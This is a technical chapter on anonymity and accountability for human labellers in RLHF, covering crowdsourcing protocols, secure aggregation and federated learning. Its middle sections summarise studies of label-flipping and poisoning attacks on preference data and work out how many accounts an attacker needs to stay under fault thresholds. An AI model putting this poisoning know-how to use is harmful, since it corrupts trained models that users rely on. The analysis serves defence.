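Known answers are expensive, because somebody reliable has to work them out first. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that does without them, as long as several people label each item. For comparisons with two choices, a simple version works as follows:

1. Take the majority's choice on each comparison as provisionally correct.
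2. Estimate each labeller's error rate $e_j$ from how often they differ from the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the probability $p$ that the first response is better for each comparison, giving more weight to labellers with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities from step 3 as the provisional answers, until the numbers stop changing.

If both responses are equally likely to be better before anyone votes, step 3 uses the formula

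$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \prod_{j\ \text{chose first}} \frac{1-e_j}{e_j} \; \times \prod_{j\ \text{chose second}} \frac{e_j}{1-e_j}.$$

Suppose two careless labellers choose the first response and Ruth, who is careful, chooses the second. Each careless vote multiplies the odds that the first response is better by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, and Ruth's vote divides them by $0.9/0.1 = 9$. The odds are then $2.25/9 = 0.25$, so the second response is better with 80% probability. A trainer who can't link labels has to assume the average error rate of 11.5% for all three votes, and would conclude with 88% confidence that the first response is better.

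In step 2, the method averages over all of a labeller's labels. If each label might come from a different person, the method has only one label to estimate each error rate from, and it can do no better than a majority vote.

The full model gives each labeller a separate error rate for each possible correct answer. This identifies people who always pick the response on the left. Their votes are the same whichever response is better, so they contain no information and the model gives them no weight. However, the model assumes that labellers make their mistakes independently, so it may rate workers who copy from the same chatbot as reliable and mark down a careful labeller who disagrees with them.

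### One submission per task in ZebraLancer

Researchers who design crowdsourcing systems have tried for years to keep workers both anonymous and accountable. Lu, Tang and Wang (2018) review several attempts in *ZebraLancer*. Li and Cao let workers generate their own pseudonyms, so a dishonest worker can invent extra ones. Rahaman and colleagues use group signatures with a manager who can identify and exclude workers who misbehave. On Mechanical Turk, requesters can easily link a worker's tasks through the worker's ID.

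ZebraLancer has no manager who can open signatures. It prevents anonymous workers from filling several places in the same task. It also protects workers from a dishonest trainer who orders 50 answers, then submits 30 false ones to make the 20 real answers look wrong and avoid paying for them.

To submit an answer, an enrolled labeller computes a tag,

$$\mathrm{tag} = H(\mathrm{task}, \mathrm{secret\ key}),$$

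and proves in zero knowledge that the key has a certificate and that the tag is correct. The tag is a pseudonym per context, with the task as the context. A program on a blockchain, a public ledger kept jointly by many computers, rejects any submission that repeats a tag. The trainer has to authenticate in the same way, so it can't answer its own task with the credential it used to publish it.

The program also handles payment. The trainer deposits the budget in advance, decrypts the answers, calculates the rewards and proves that they follow the announced rule. If no valid proof arrives in time, the program divides the budget equally among the labellers.

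Lu and colleagues tried this on image annotation. They set up five tasks that collected between three and 11 answers and paid only those who agreed with the majority. The test network had four PCs, one of which simulated all the workers. Creating an anonymous submission took 62 to 78 seconds, and verifying it took about 6 to 11 milliseconds. The trainer needed 56 gigabytes of memory and almost two hours to prove which of two options had won among 11 answers. The trial shows that the protocol runs, but it did not test whether the protocol makes real labellers more careful.

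The trainer can learn more about a labeller's quality when each task contains more labels. If every comparison is a separate task, a labeller needs about three and a half hours of computing to submit 200 comparisons, and the trainer sees only unlinked labels. If one task is a batch of 200 with 20 test questions, the labeller needs about a minute of computing, and the trainer gets the linked series of labels that the 96% calculation uses. But the trainer can't link one batch to the next, so a labeller who got eight of the 20 test questions wrong starts the next task with no record. Lu and colleagues list support for reputation as an open problem.

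### A score that the trainer can update but not read

*AVeCQ* (Koutsos, Damle and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that adds such a reputation. Each labeller carries a hidden quality score from task to task and proves that the score is high enough without revealing it or any earlier task.

The score comes from two counts, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which both start at 1. If a labeller's answer matches the final answer for the task, which may be the majority's choice, $\alpha$ goes up by one, and otherwise $\beta$ does. The score is

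$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

After 18 matches and two mismatches, Ruth's score is $19/22$, or 86%. A careless labeller with 12 matches and eight mismatches scores $13/22$, or 59%. If a task requires more than 75%, as in an example in the paper, Ruth qualifies but the careless labeller doesn't. New labellers start at 50% and need three matches in a row to qualify. A careless labeller has about a one in five chance of doing this, so a trainer who wants the score to be reliable would also have to require a minimum number of past answers.

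The trainer has to change the counts without seeing them. AVeCQ hides each count in a commitment, a sealed value that its maker can't change later. In multiplicative notation, the commitment to a count $q$ is $g^q h^r$, where $r$ is a random number. Multiplying two commitments adds the counts inside them:

$$g^{q} h^{r} \times g^{1} h^{s} = g^{q+1} h^{r+s}$$

In the small group modulo 23, let $g = 2$ and $h = 3$. A count of 5 with $r = 1$ gives the commitment $2^5 \times 3 = 96 = 4$. To add one, the trainer picks $s = 2$ and multiplies by $2 \times 3^2 = 18$. The result, $72 = 3$, equals $2^6 \times 3^3$, which is a commitment to 6.

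A task then proceeds in five steps:

1. The labeller takes the commitment from their last task and disguises it with a fresh random number, so that nobody recognises it.
2. The labeller encrypts the answer and a payment address for the trainer. They also prove in zero knowledge that they are enrolled, that the hidden score appears somewhere in a public list of all scores, and that it meets the requirement.
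3. The labeller adds a tag, which is a hash of the old commitment and the identity number they gave the issuer when they enrolled.
4. The trainer determines the final answer, adds 1 or 0 to each hidden count, puts the new commitments on the list and pays.
5. The labeller receives a proof that the trainer followed the announced rule, and can complain to the issuer if the proof is wrong.

The tag in step 3 stops labellers from ignoring a bad result. A labeller whose score has just dropped might want to reuse the previous, better one, but the old commitment would produce the same tag again. Labellers therefore have to wait for the trainer's update before starting another task. Waiting after every comparison would be impractical, so AVeCQ is better suited to batches.

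The tag is also the weakest point for anonymity. The issuer knows everyone's identity number, so if it also knew the old commitment, it could compute each labeller's tag and see whose matches. The trainer therefore mixes an extra random number into the commitment and tells only the labeller that number. In the running example, however, the trainer and the vendor who enrols the labellers are business partners, and if the trainer passed on its records, the vendor could identify the labellers in their next task. Short identity numbers add another risk. Koutsos and colleagues suggest using a US Social Security number, but there are only about a billion of these, so a trainer might be able to find the right one by trying them all. Long random identity numbers would prevent such guessing, but the vendor would still know which number belongs to each labeller.

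#### What it costs

With a list of up to eight million scores, a labeller needed just under 23 seconds to produce the proof, and the trainer verified it in about 24 milliseconds. For a majority vote, the trainer then needed 4.2 seconds per labeller to prove that the answer and the score update were handled correctly. Doing this separately for all 200,000 comparisons would take almost ten days on the test server.

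Koutsos and colleagues also simulated whole tasks with existing data. In one, 39 workers judged whether a picture contained a duck, and the task took less than eight minutes, including the time the blockchain needed. ZebraLancer took almost two hours for the proof on 11 answers, but it ran on a PC rather than a 40-core server. Each submission to the blockchain would have cost a worker $3.68 at January 2023 prices. At that rate, 200,000 separate submissions would cost about $736,000. A trainer and a vendor could avoid most of this cost by using an ordinary public log instead of a blockchain, but they would then need somebody else to enforce the payments.

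### What the trainer learns from each system

| System | Two submissions to one task | Submissions to different tasks | Past quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent worker numbers | Linked | Linked | The complete record |
| ZebraLancer | Linked, and the second is rejected | Not linked | Nothing |
| AVeCQ | Linked, and the second is rejected | Not linked | Whether the score meets the requirement |

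In both ZebraLancer and AVeCQ, the trainer still reads the answers and has to pay somebody. A labeller who uses one payment address for two tasks links those tasks, so ZebraLancer's labellers create a new address each time. A strict score requirement also narrows down who the labeller could be. If only 12 of the 1,000 labellers have a score above 95%, anyone who takes part in a task with that requirement must be one of those 12. CrowdBC, an earlier system, published the scores in plain text, and Koutsos and colleagues warn that this could reveal who the workers are.

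AVeCQ can keep a careless labeller out of future tasks without linking the tasks they have already done. Callbacks, a more general technique for anonymous reputation, have the same aim. But the trainer can't tell from a low score which labels caused it. If a labeller's score drops below 75% in June, the trainer can't find and remove the labels they submitted in March. To do that, it would still need a linkable signature on each label.

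The score also depends on the honesty of the trainers who update it. Labellers will complain if their score is too low but have no reason to if it is too high, so a trainer could raise a friend's score. Koutsos and colleagues acknowledge this in a later version of the paper and propose rewards for outsiders who check the published proofs. They also point out that if a vote is close, a trainer can reverse the result with the help of two labellers. Everyone who answered correctly would then lose money and reputation.

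### When the labeller simply disagrees

Preferences between two responses are less clear-cut than whether a picture contains a duck. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long, and warns that some tasks may have no single correct preference. On such tasks, a system that counts every departure from the majority as an error will punish people for their opinions. One of the simulated tasks for AVeCQ was a poll about fear of COVID-19 in Spanish cities, with the three most common of five answers as the result. A rule that rewards only common answers would lower the score of a person with an unusual level of fear, even though they hadn't made a mistake.

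Suppose that eight of the 20 test questions are about medical advice, and that the trainer has marked the more direct response as correct because most labellers prefer it. Ruth reads every question carefully, but she thinks a chatbot should send people to a doctor, so she chooses the more cautious response all eight times. She gets the other 12 questions right. For eight errors in 20, the calculation from the start of this section gives a 96% probability that she is careless. It assumes that labellers agree about what is right and differ only in how careful they are, so it counts her disagreement as evidence of carelessness.

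Research on annotation suggests that such cases are common. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, whereas random mistakes would have averaged out. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts on which annotators disagreed about whether the language was hateful or merely offensive. The annotators had also highlighted the words that led to their decisions. The words highlighted by two annotators overlapped about as much when they chose different labels (0.586 on average) as when they agreed (0.568). Those who disagreed had evidently noticed the same things but drawn the line between hateful and offensive differently. This is good evidence against misreading, though only for one kind of judgement.

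*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts also disagree: mental health experts rated the safety of chatbot responses differently because they held different clinical philosophies. The paper argues that averaging can't settle such differences. A trainer who removed the outliers would be choosing one philosophy without noticing. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly argues that a reward model can hide answers that a minority reasonably prefers, because it pools everyone's judgements into a single score.

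But not every unusual label expresses a considered view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing feedback data, the majority judgement of harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Quality control therefore has a large effect on what a model learns, and a trainer needs a way to remove noise without removing dissent. A person's reliability can also change over a day, which a single lifetime score can't capture. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that labels vary with a rater's state while working as well as with their lasting views.

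Ruth's full record would clear her of carelessness. All eight of her supposed errors concern medical advice, and a labeller who gets 40% of questions wrong on every topic would answer the other 12 correctly only about once in 460 times. But AVeCQ reduces the record to a single score, and Ruth's is 59%, the same as the careless labeller's. The score protects her privacy by hiding the pattern in her answers, which is the evidence in her favour. If the trainer saw that pattern, it would learn that one of its labellers holds cautious views about medicine, which could help identify her. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a dataset in which demographic factors predicted how people disagreed about safety.

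Trainers can avoid part of the problem by choosing test questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the labeller's opinions. For example, if one of two responses answers a different question from the one in the prompt, the other is better. When labellers with good records disagree on a test question, the trainer should stop using it as a test.

Trainers can also check whether labellers agree with themselves by showing them the same comparison twice, some days apart and with the responses in the opposite order. If mistakes are independent, a labeller with a 10% error rate contradicts themselves in $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$ of such pairs, and one with a 40% error rate does so in 48%. Ruth's views don't affect the result, because she prefers the cautious response both times. Ten contradictions in 20 pairs would raise the probability that a labeller is careless from 5% to 91%, without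 anyone having to decide which response is better.

This test still needs a series of labels from each labeller, but the trainer could feed the results into a hidden score like AVeCQ's, which accepts any rule that its proofs can express. The two labels in a pair would share a pseudonym so that the trainer could compare them, but different pairs would stay unlinked. The score would measure labellers' consistency, not their opinions. It would not catch labellers who copy from a chatbot, since a chatbot may well give the same answer twice.

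## Attacks spread over many accounts

A saboteur, unlike a careless labeller, has a reason to work through several accounts. In the running example, each of ten accounts contains 100 poisoned comparisons, so linking one bad label to the others from the same account exposes 99 more. If one attacker controlled 250 accounts and poisoned four comparisons in each, linking would expose only three more. Whether such an attack is realistic depends on how many poisoned labels it needs and how easily the attacker can get accounts.

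### How many poisoned labels an attack needs

Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, review experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which 1% to 5% of the data was enough to steer a model. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, later found effects at a smaller share in reward models trained on about 102,000 comparisons. Reversing 0.5% of the labels, or about 510, lowered the safety score of a model with 1 billion parameters from 92.3 to 83.1, and reversing 5% lowered it to 71.8. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the score fell from 94.9 to 86.9 at 0.5% and 75.1 at 5%. Scores for ordinary chat hardly changed, so a general quality check would have missed the damage. Reversing randomly chosen labels had almost no effect on safety, even at 5%.

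The running example also has 0.5% of its labels poisoned. But Shi and colleagues could pick labels from the whole dataset, whereas ten labellers see only 2,000 of the 200,000 comparisons. An attacker with 250 accounts would see 50,000 and could choose the most damaging to mislabel. Spreading an attack over more accounts may therefore make it more effective as well as harder to link.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, considered a labeller who can change only the choices, not the prompts or responses. They reversed 5% of 160,800 comparisons to lengthen the responses of three models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Average length rose by between 55% and 163%. With 20% to 30% fewer reversals, it still rose by between 27% and 127%.

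Dutta and colleagues tried to make a model respond harmfully to one kind of request. When they poisoned 1% of the preference data, a model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful responses to 72% of these requests. When they poisoned 10%, the rate was 86%. The rates for ordinary requests were 24% and 28%. This attack changes prompts as well as choices, so a labeller who only compares ready-made responses could not carry it out.

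The smallest number comes from *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), which studied feedback from ordinary chatbot users. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 poisoned items mixed with 10,000 normal ones. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about financial news, the model picked the false one 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned items, not their share. The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In one such test, it gave poisoned answers only 16% of the time, although half of its 10,000 training items were poisoned. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions when 200 of 2,000 items were poisoned.

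### What theory adds

Some theoretical work suggests that attackers need far more data. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analysed an attacker who adds new comparisons to a dataset in order to give the model particular parameters $\theta^\dagger$. For direct preference optimisation, the attacker needs at least

$$2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\Big(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu\rVert-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\Big)^2\right\rceil-\bar n$$

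new comparisons. Here $\theta_\mu$ are the parameters of the model before training, $\lambda$ sets how strongly training holds the model to them, $\epsilon'$ is the error the attacker tolerates, $\xi$ is a constant of about 0.28 and $\bar n$ is the number of clean comparisons. If the first term is 50,000 and the dataset has 10,000 clean comparisons, the attacker needs at least 40,000 more. But if the dataset has 200,000, the formula gives a negative number and therefore no protection.

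Nika and colleagues also calculated how many added comparisons are always enough for an attack, and this number grows in proportion to the size of the clean dataset. It is an upper bound, so a cleverer attack might need fewer, although Yang and colleagues interpret it as the number an attacker must add.

Yang and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of labels an attacker must reverse to make the model settle at $\theta^\dagger$. In the simplified models they studied, reversing a label shifts the gradient of the training loss by a fixed vector of length at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is a training setting. The shifts must cancel $g^\dagger$, the gradient that the clean data produce at $\theta^\dagger$, which takes at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ reversals. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a gradient of length 200, the attacker needs at least 1,000 reversals.

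The clean gradient is a sum over all comparisons, so it grows with the number of honest labels that contradict the attacker's aim. Honest labels on other subjects should add little to it. This fits Hillel and colleagues' suggested explanation for their result, that most normal feedback neither supports nor opposes the poison. A trainer should therefore worry more about the poisoned share within one subject than about the share of the whole dataset. If all 1,000 poisoned labels in the running example are among 10,000 comparisons about medicine, they make up 10% of those comparisons.

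None of these formulas depends on the number of accounts, because training treats a label in the same way whoever signed it.

### From labels to accounts

Suppose a penalty requires $q$ linked faults and the trainer catches every poisoned label. An account can then contribute at most $q-1$ poisoned labels without penalty, so an attacker who wants to place $B$ of them needs at least

$$\frac{B}{q-1}$$

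accounts. For 1,000 labels and $q=5$, this is 250 accounts. Only labels that an investigation ties to the harm can count as faults, because an honest labeller makes about ten ordinary mistakes in 200 comparisons.

The table applies the bound to the running example.

| Poisoned labels | Share of the dataset | Accounts needed without a penalty | Accounts needed to stay below $q=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
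| 100 | 0.05% | 1 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 250 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 10 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 50 | 2,500 |

An attacker can't hide a 5% attack this way, because even if all 1,000 of the vendor's labellers worked for the attacker, they could place only 4,000 poisoned labels without reaching the threshold. A 0.5% attack would need a quarter of the labellers. An attack with 100 labels would need only 25 accounts, but the evidence that so few labels are enough comes mostly from multiple-choice tests on a small model.

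### When the trainer misses some of the poison

A trainer that caught every poisoned label could delete them all without linking anything. In practice, it will miss some, so an attacker needs fewer accounts. If the trainer catches each poisoned label with probability $p$, an account with $m$ poisoned labels has $pm$ detected faults on average. To keep that average at $q-1$, the attacker needs about $pB/(q-1)$ accounts.

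This plan is risky for the attacker, because some accounts will have more detected faults than average. At $p=50\%$, for example, 125 accounts with eight poisoned labels each would have four detected faults on average, but more than a third would have five or more. The last column of the table shows how many accounts the attacker needs so that at most one in 20 reaches the threshold, assuming that the trainer catches or misses each label independently.

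| Chance of catching a poisoned label | Accounts needed for an average of four detected faults | Accounts needed for at most a 5% risk each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 250 | 250 |
| 50% | 125 | 200 |
| 25% | 63 | 112 |
| 10% | 25 | 50 |

If the trainer catches only 2% of poisoned labels, five accounts that poison all their labels have an average of four detected faults each. The threshold then does little to force the attacker to spread the poisoned labels over more accounts.

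The detection rate may not be high. Dutta and colleagues tried six existing defences against their attack on a model with 1 billion parameters and 10% poisoned data. Without a defence, the attack worked on 76% of the targeted requests. The best defence reduced this to 53%, and the other five left it at 70% or more. These figures measure the attack's success, not the share of poisoned labels found, but they suggest that many of the poisoned labels would go undetected.

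### Making accounts harder to multiply

The bound protects a trainer only if attackers struggle to get accounts. The most direct safeguard is to issue one credential per verified person. Group signatures do not enforce this by themselves, so the vendor has to compare identity documents with those already in its register.

This check requires people who wanted to stay anonymous to show the vendor a passport or something similar, and those without valid identity documents can't work at all. It also covers only one vendor, so someone who enrols with three vendors has three credentials unless the vendors share a register. That register would list everybody in the trade.

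A second safeguard limits how much each credential can sign. If signatures are unlinkable, a saboteur could otherwise poison 1,000 comparisons from one account unnoticed. A technique called k-times anonymous authentication gives each member $k$ unlinkable signatures per period and exposes any attempt to make more. A simple version uses the pseudonym per context. Ruth's software numbers her signatures from 1 to $k$, and the period and the number $i$ together serve as the scope:

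$$\mathrm{nym}_i = H(\mathrm{period}, i)^{u}$$

The software also proves that $i$ is within the limit. If the limit is 200, Ruth would have to reuse a number for her 201st signature, and the trainer would reject the repeated pseudonym. Some versions let the trainer work out the signer's identity from the two signatures that share a pseudonym. The software can show $i$, which reveals roughly how much of the limit the signer has used, or hide it with a longer proof.

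A limit of 200 labels per account only guarantees that 1,000 poisoned labels come from at least five accounts. The trainer can't lower the limit much without preventing honest labellers from doing their work, but it could set a separate limit for each subject. If each labeller may judge only ten comparisons about medicine, placing 1,000 poisoned labels on that subject takes at least 100 accounts, even if the trainer never catches any of them. However, a doctor on the project would also have to stop after ten, even though the doctor's labels might be the best.

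Device binding keeps the secret number inside a security chip that can sign with it but does not release it, so an attacker can't copy the credential to another machine or buy it as a file. But every labeller needs suitable hardware and has to enrol again after losing it. The vendor also has to revoke the lost credential, or labellers could easily get a second credential by replacing a device.

### Rented accounts

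A verified person with a genuine device can still let someone else do the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a market in which people buy, sell and rent accounts for AI training platforms, including Scale AI's Outlier. Pay depends on the country, so workers in places such as Kenya seek access to European or North American accounts and share the earnings with the owners. One worker said an account owner in Canada let him keep half of the earnings.

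To test how such accounts come about, one of the reporters posed as a resident of Spain and met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an Outlier account with the reporter's address, phone number and identity card. The man used an internet connection that appeared to come from a Spanish home. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of the card. A rule of one credential per person would not have kept the man from opening the account, because the identity card belonged to a real person who had no account yet.

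Briefly's *AI training is booming*, quoting a Business Insider investigation, reports that at least 100 Facebook groups sold access to real and fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content.

The number of these accounts is hard to estimate because most figures come from the sellers. One seller asked the AlgorithmWatch reporters for $70, then for another $30, and delivered nothing. If the sellers were honest, 250 accounts at $70 each would cost $17,500. A man who said he managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. With $q=5$ and perfect detection, 40 accounts could place 160 poisoned labels without penalty. The people in the investigation wanted wages and showed no interest in changing a model, but a saboteur could use the same market.

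A saboteur who rents 40 accounts signs with 40 unrelated secrets, so no form of linking can connect the accounts. Opening the signatures helps little, because it identifies the 40 owners, who may never have seen the labels. Non-frameability does not protect these owners, because the signatures did come from their credentials. Device binding makes renting somewhat less convenient, but an owner can leave the computer on and let the renter control it remotely.

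Several workers can also share one account, as AlgorithmWatch reports family members sometimes do. A linked record then mixes the work of careful and careless people, and a penalty affects them all.

Anonymity may even make rented accounts harder to detect. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it looks for fraud using "real-time behavioral signals", and it blocked accounts. If labellers submitted work through an anonymous channel, the platform would lose much of this information, such as whether 40 accounts share a computer.

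### What linking still achieves

Linking is a poor way to find more poisoned labels when an attack is spread over 250 accounts. Of the 199 other labels from a saboteur's account, three (1.5%) are poisoned and about ten are honest mistakes. The poisoned share is 0.5% in the whole dataset, and almost half among a saboteur's other labels when the attack uses ten accounts.

A trainer can reduce the damage without linking. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes removing the $K$ comparisons that could do the most harm if an attacker had reversed their labels, or giving such comparisons less weight. The trainer can identify these comparisons before training, without knowing which labels an attacker changed. The paper's guarantees cover any attack on at most $K$ labels, however many accounts it comes from. But the method also discards honest labels,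 perhaps some of the most informative ones, and removal helps most when the attacker concentrated on the comparisons that the trainer removes.

Linking works better if the trainer limits it to the subject of the attack. Suppose the 10,000 comparisons about medicine are divided evenly, so that each labeller judges ten. A saboteur who poisons four of them gets at least 40% wrong. An honest labeller with a 5% error rate has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting four or more wrong, so on average fewer than one of the 750 honest labellers would look as bad. The trainer would need reliable answers to the medical comparisons and would see which ten medical labels came from the same person, but the rest of that person's work would stay unlinked. The attacker could look less suspicious by poisoning only two comparisons per account, but would then need 500 accounts, which is half the workforce.

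Linking faults over a longer period also means that an attacker needs more accounts to repeat an attack. After an attack with four detected faults per account, all 250 accounts are one fault away from a penalty, so a second attack of the same size needs another 250. If accounts got new pseudonyms each month and old faults did not carry over, the attacker could reuse the same 250. The drawback of linking is that a fault an honest labeller makes in March can still count against them in June.

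## Anonymous clients in federated learning

In federated learning, a client sends an update in every round it joins, so a saboteur who takes part for months submits many updates. Linking them could reveal a lot, but in systems designed for privacy, the server can't read individual updates, so an investigator has little to examine.

### How secure aggregation hides an update

Mishra and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes reconstruct training examples from a client's update. Secure aggregation therefore reveals only the sum of the updates to the server.

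One way to do this is to add random masks that cancel out. A real update is a long list of numbers, and the client masks each of them. For a simpler example, suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. A and B share 31, A and C share 58, and B and C share 12.

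| Hospital | Update | Masks | Value the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +31, +58 | 93 |
| B | 7 | −31, +12 | 88 |
| C | 2 | −58, −12 | 32 |

The masked values add up to 213, or 13 modulo 100, which is the sum of 4, 7 and 2. Each value looks random by itself. If a hospital drops out halfway, its partners' masks no longer cancel. Clients therefore give each other pieces of their secrets in advance, so that the clients that remain can rebuild the missing masks.

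Another way is to split each update between two servers. If Hospital A's update is 4, it could send 61 to one server and 43 to the other, since they add up to 104, which is 4 modulo 100. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and the two exchange only their totals. The hospitals don't need to coordinate, but the servers must not collude.

Either way, the server loses the evidence for later attribution. FLForensics finds malicious clients by multiplying the gradient of a failure with each client's update. A server that has only the sum of the updates $g^{(i)}$ can calculate

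$$\nabla\ell\cdot\sum_i g^{(i)} = \sum_i \nabla\ell\cdot g^{(i)},$$

which is the total of all the clients' scores. This shows which rounds pushed the model towards the failure, but not which clients did. If the server knows who took part in each round, it can still compare rounds with and without a particular client, and over many rounds this might point to a suspect. Anonymous participation removes that clue too.

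Hospital A can sign its masked value to prove that an enrolled client sent 93, but nobody can tell from 93 whether the update was harmful. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) describes secure aggregation as protecting privacy "at the expense of camouflaging adversaries".

### AnoFel hides clients and traces nobody

AnoFel protects clients more than the other systems described here, but it also holds them least accountable. Before joining, a client gets a certificate for its dataset from the source of the data, such as a hospital. It then posts a commitment to the dataset and its own key on a public bulletin board, along with a zero-knowledge proof that one of the recognised certifiers signed the data. The proof doesn't show which one, because the certifier's name could reveal what kind of data the client has.

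In each round, the client encrypts its update for a committee of aggregators, signs it with a new key and proves that it owns one of the commitments on the board. The committee adds up the encrypted updates and decrypts only the total. Nobody can connect an update to a registration or to another update from the same client, even if the server is malicious. This guarantee requires at least two honest clients in every round, because with only one, clients colluding with the server could subtract their own updates from the total and recover the honest client's.

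AnoFel has no linker and no opener. If a client submitted two updates in one round, nothing in the messages would repeat, because each has a new key. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi assume that clients may cheat when they register but follow the protocol during training, so their only protection against poisoning is the certificate for the dataset. It stops a client from registering invented records, but the labels in records signed by a hospital can still be wrong. A client could also register good data and then send an unrelated update.

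Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi leave malicious behaviour during training to future work. They suggest that clients could prove they trained correctly on the registered data. Such proofs would prevent invented updates, but an update calculated correctly from poisoned data would still pass.

The privacy protections also have fairly large drawbacks. With 512 clients, each client takes 1.25 seconds per round to produce its proof, although anyone can verify it in about 5 milliseconds. For a model with 832,000 parameters, encryption increases the update from 1.6 to 124 megabytes. The committee also adds random noise to each total to make it hard to tell from the model whether a particular record was in the training data. In the hardest of three image tests, the noise reduced accuracy from 44% to 33%.

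### VeilFL reveals a handle before a name

VeilFL is for groups such as research consortia, whose members want to take part privately but may have to act against a member who repeatedly breaks the rules. Because a client can break a rule by accident, Mishra and colleagues consider naming a client after one fault too harsh. VeilFL first links an anonymous client's faults to each other and allows the client to be identified only after $q$ faults.

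Two committees hold the keys for these steps. The tracing committee has a secret $y$ and publishes $Y = g^y$. The identification committee has a secret $\kappa$ and publishes $K = g^\kappa$. Each secret exists only in pieces, and a set number of members, such as five out of nine, must cooperate to use it.

#### What the client registers and sends

To enrol, a client picks a secret $u$ and calculates $J = K^u$. The issuer checks the client's identity and writes $J$ next to the client's name in a private directory. It also issues a BBS certificate on $u$ after the client proves that the certificate and $J$ contain the same secret. A client that renews its certificate must keep the same $u$, so renewal doesn't erase its faults.

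At the start of each round, the two servers that add up the updates sign a description of the round. The client then prepares its submission:

1. It hashes the description to a group element $\hat g$ and calculates the pseudonym $N = \hat g^{u}$. This is a pseudonym per context, with the round as the context, so only submissions from the same round share it.
2. It picks a random number $\rho$ and calculates the tracing pair $(R,S) = (g^\rho,\ g^u Y^\rho)$, which is an encryption of $g^u$ for the tracing committee.
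3. It splits the update into two shares and prepares a private message for each server, containing a share and the data needed to check the update's length.
4. It disguises its certificate and proves that the certificate, $N$ and the tracing pair all contain the same $u$. This proof also covers a hash of each private message.

The hashes are necessary because each server receives only half of the update. If the client proved its membership to each server separately, the servers could verify that both halves came from enrolled clients but not that they belonged together. Each message also contains a random number, so nobody can test guesses about the update against the public hash.

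#### Checking the length of an update nobody can see

A client that sends an enormous update can outweigh everyone else in the sum. The servers therefore check its length with a protocol called PINE, which tests whether

$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_d^2 \le \mathcal{B}$$

for an update $(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ without revealing it to either server. With a bound of $\mathcal{B} = 100$, the update $(6,7)$ passes because its squares add up to 85. The update $(9,6)$ fails with 117.

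The servers do arithmetic modulo a fixed number, which a dishonest client could try to exploit. For example, if the modulus is 101, the squares of the entries in $(10,1)$ add up to 101, which leaves a remainder of 0 and appears to meet the bound. PINE separately checks for this wraparound, so the bound applies to the actual sum of squares.

VeilFL counts only failing the length check and sending two different submissions in one round as faults. A message that gets lost or arrives twice doesn't count as a fault. Anyone can confirm a double submission by comparing the public parts of the two messages. The length check depends on the private messages, so the public log accepts a reported failure only when both servers have signed a statement that the update failed.

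#### From a fault to a handle to a name

Once the log has confirmed a fault, members of the tracing committee use their pieces of $y$ to calculate $R^y$, without putting $y$ itself together. The log then obtains

$$U = \frac{S}{R^y} = \frac{g^u Y^\rho}{g^{\rho y}} = g^u.$$

This is the client's handle. It is the same for all of the client's faults, whatever the round, so the log can count them. If the count reaches $q$, the identification committee may calculate

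$$J = U^\kappa = g^{u\kappa} = K^u,$$

and the issuer looks up $J$ in its directory.

In the small group modulo 23 with $g = 2$, let $u = 5$, $y = 3$ and $\kappa = 7$. The identification committee's public key is $K = 2^7 = 13$, and the issuer's directory lists $J = 13^5 = 4$ next to the client's name. With $\rho = 4$, the tracing pair is $(16, 18)$, the same numbers as in Ruth's signature. After a fault, the tracing committee decrypts it in the same way to the handle 9, which doesn't appear in the directory. The identification committee computes $9^7 = 4$ only after $q$ faults, and then finds the client's name next to 4 in the directory.

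#### Why the handle alone gives no name

In the basic group signature scheme, the register lists $g^u$ next to each name, so whoever decrypts a signature can look up the signer immediately. VeilFL's directory lists $K^u$ instead. Computing $K^u$ from $g^u$ requires either the client's $u$ or the committee's $\kappa$. Computing it from the public values alone is the Diffie-Hellman problem, which nobody knows a feasible way to solve.

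The issuer might try a shortcut. It already has everyone's $J$, so it would only have to test which one matches a given $U$. In a group of realistic size, this test is also infeasible under a standard assumption. But a pairing would make it easy if the identification committee had published its key in the second of the pairing's groups as well, as $g_2^\kappa$. Anyone with the directory could then check whether

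$$\mathrm{pair}(U, g_2^\kappa) = \mathrm{pair}(J, g_2)$$

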